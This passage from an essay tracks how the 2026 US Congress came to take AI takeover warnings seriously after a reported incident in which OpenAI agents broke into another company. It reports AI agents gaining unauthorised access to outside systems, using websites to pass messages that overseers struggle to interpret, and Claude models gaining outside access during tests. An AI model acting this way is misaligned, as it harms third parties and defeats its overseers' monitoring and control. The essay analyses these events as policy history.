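The published accounts do not describe how senators reacted to the comparison. They also do not quote anyone at the hearing naming *The Terminator*, though reporters quoted only a small part of the two-hour session.

### Laughter, or a different kind of disbelief

At the hearing, a witness answered a question that might have come from a film by citing something researchers had already observed. In 2023, a witness would have had to answer it with a forecast. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

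If people use fiction because history offers few real examples, as Drezner suggested, the hack gave them one. It didn't threaten the world, but it showed the first steps toward such a threat. A speaker who needs to explain why a machine would deceive its makers can now cite the Hugging Face incident instead of Skynet. OpenAI's own spokesman called the incident a warning about the risks of more capable AI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That admission makes it difficult to ridicule a witness for raising the same danger.

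Many people still dismissed the larger warning. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" on 14 September, almost eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. About a week later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress scoffed at apocalyptic predictions as a money grab by companies they distrusted.

People who call a warning about AI a "hoax" or a "money grab" are accusing the speaker of lying or of having an ulterior motive, whereas a joke about a scientist who has seen too many Terminator films calls the scientist silly. An advocate can't answer that accusation by explaining that the danger has nothing to do with metal skeletons. Evidence from people who don't work for an AI company would help more, and so would a proposal that costs the companies money.

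The main objection at the hearing concerned China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared that concern. Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. All of them took the danger seriously enough to argue about the drawbacks of a response.

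So the giggle factor seems to have weakened among the officials who dealt with the hack, while journalists used the film to name a news event. Others invoked older monsters, as in the quotation in the title of Hale's *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (2026). That image has an advantage over Skynet in 2026 because it reflects the fact that some of the loudest warnings were coming from the people building the technology.

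Hawley used plainer language, calling the agents "a product" and saying that its makers should be responsible if it did serious damage, Roll Call reported. "Rogue" makes an agent sound like a villain with a will of its own, and a company might be happy to let the agent take the blame. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that this matters in court because many criminal laws, which Congress wrote with humans in mind, require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer is liable for certain harms whether or not anyone intended them.

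### What else happened that summer

The timing of the change in tone suggests that the hack was not its only cause. In August, Congress responded to the hack mostly with questions about security. Open talk of extinction became much more common in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of putting competition before safety.

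Within about two days, Hawley had opened his investigation and Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of those talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the negotiations. Blumenthal's letter is the exception because, although he wrote it the day after Coxon resigned, it is about the agents and cites findings on the hack from the previous two weeks.

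Coxon's warning might have drawn much less attention in a quiet summer. The hack made it plausible, and his resignation tied it to a person and a deadline, which I. J. Good's condition about docile machines had lacked for 61 years.

Rising capabilities also contributed by producing more incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, though a contractor had wrongly left the internet connection open. In early August, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the government to help build tools for deliberately pacing development. In September, OpenAI released a model that it admitted was harder to monitor. According to Stan, by the time Sanders convened senators on 16 September, research groups had reported that the agents had used at least ten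 more websites to pass messages. Ajeya Cotra, one of Sanders's speakers, had investigated the hack, so senators could ask about evidence as well as forecasts.

Politicians also faced an election in November. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him, if not the top one. That gives candidates a reason to sound worried whether or not they are persuaded. OpenAI was also lobbying for federal safety rules, and on 9 September it emailed congressional offices urging them to act. A legislator risks little by backing a cause that a leading company has endorsed, although the endorsement adds to the suspicion of a money grab.

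Lawsuits probably mattered least at this stage. On 29 September, the day before the hearing and after the letters had gone out, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the hack. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

Trump's position moved later than Congress's did. On 29 September he and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives in private, and the executives signed a commitment to safety values that Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. The hack alone probably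 didn't change his mind, because he said "hoax" in September. Pressure from voters, Congress and the industry fits the timing better, though only he knows his reasons.

A change in tone may not lead to much action. ABC News recalled that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and that Congress did little about it.

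### What a false alarm costs

The drone story gave critics a clear example of an AI warning that turned out to be fiction. Its lasting harm is harder to see, but some arithmetic helps show where it would occur.

A senator might put the chance that future AI systems will turn on their operators at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If a reliable report of a test like Hamilton's is three times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing one should move the senator's odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. When the colonel withdraws the story, the senator should go back to 10 percent, so the story does no harm.

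But the senator has also learned to trust such reports less. If the next one is true but counts for only half as much, it moves the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. The false story therefore reduces the credibility of whoever later brings a true one, even though that person may never have repeated the false one.

There is little sign that this happened in 2026. None of the officials quoted here mentioned the drone or doubted that the hack had taken place. They had far better evidence than reporters had in 2023. Those reporters were relying on a conference summary of one man's spoken remarks, and they should have called the Air Force before publishing, given the likeness to a famous plot. In 2026 the victim reported the break-in, the company responsible confirmed it, and outside investigators examined part of the record.

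The investigators examined only part of the data, however. Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had limited them to one week's worth, and Hawley complained that the company's report left out many important details. Some of what people now believe about the hack may turn out to be wrong. Casar and his colleagues allowed for this by starting their most serious sentence with "If", and they asked OpenAI to publish the logs.

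An advocate can take the same precaution. The statement "OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into another company" will probably remain true whatever investigators find next. "Skynet has arrived" is already false, and a senator who remembers that OpenAI switched off the prototype may conclude that Skynet was not very hard to stop.
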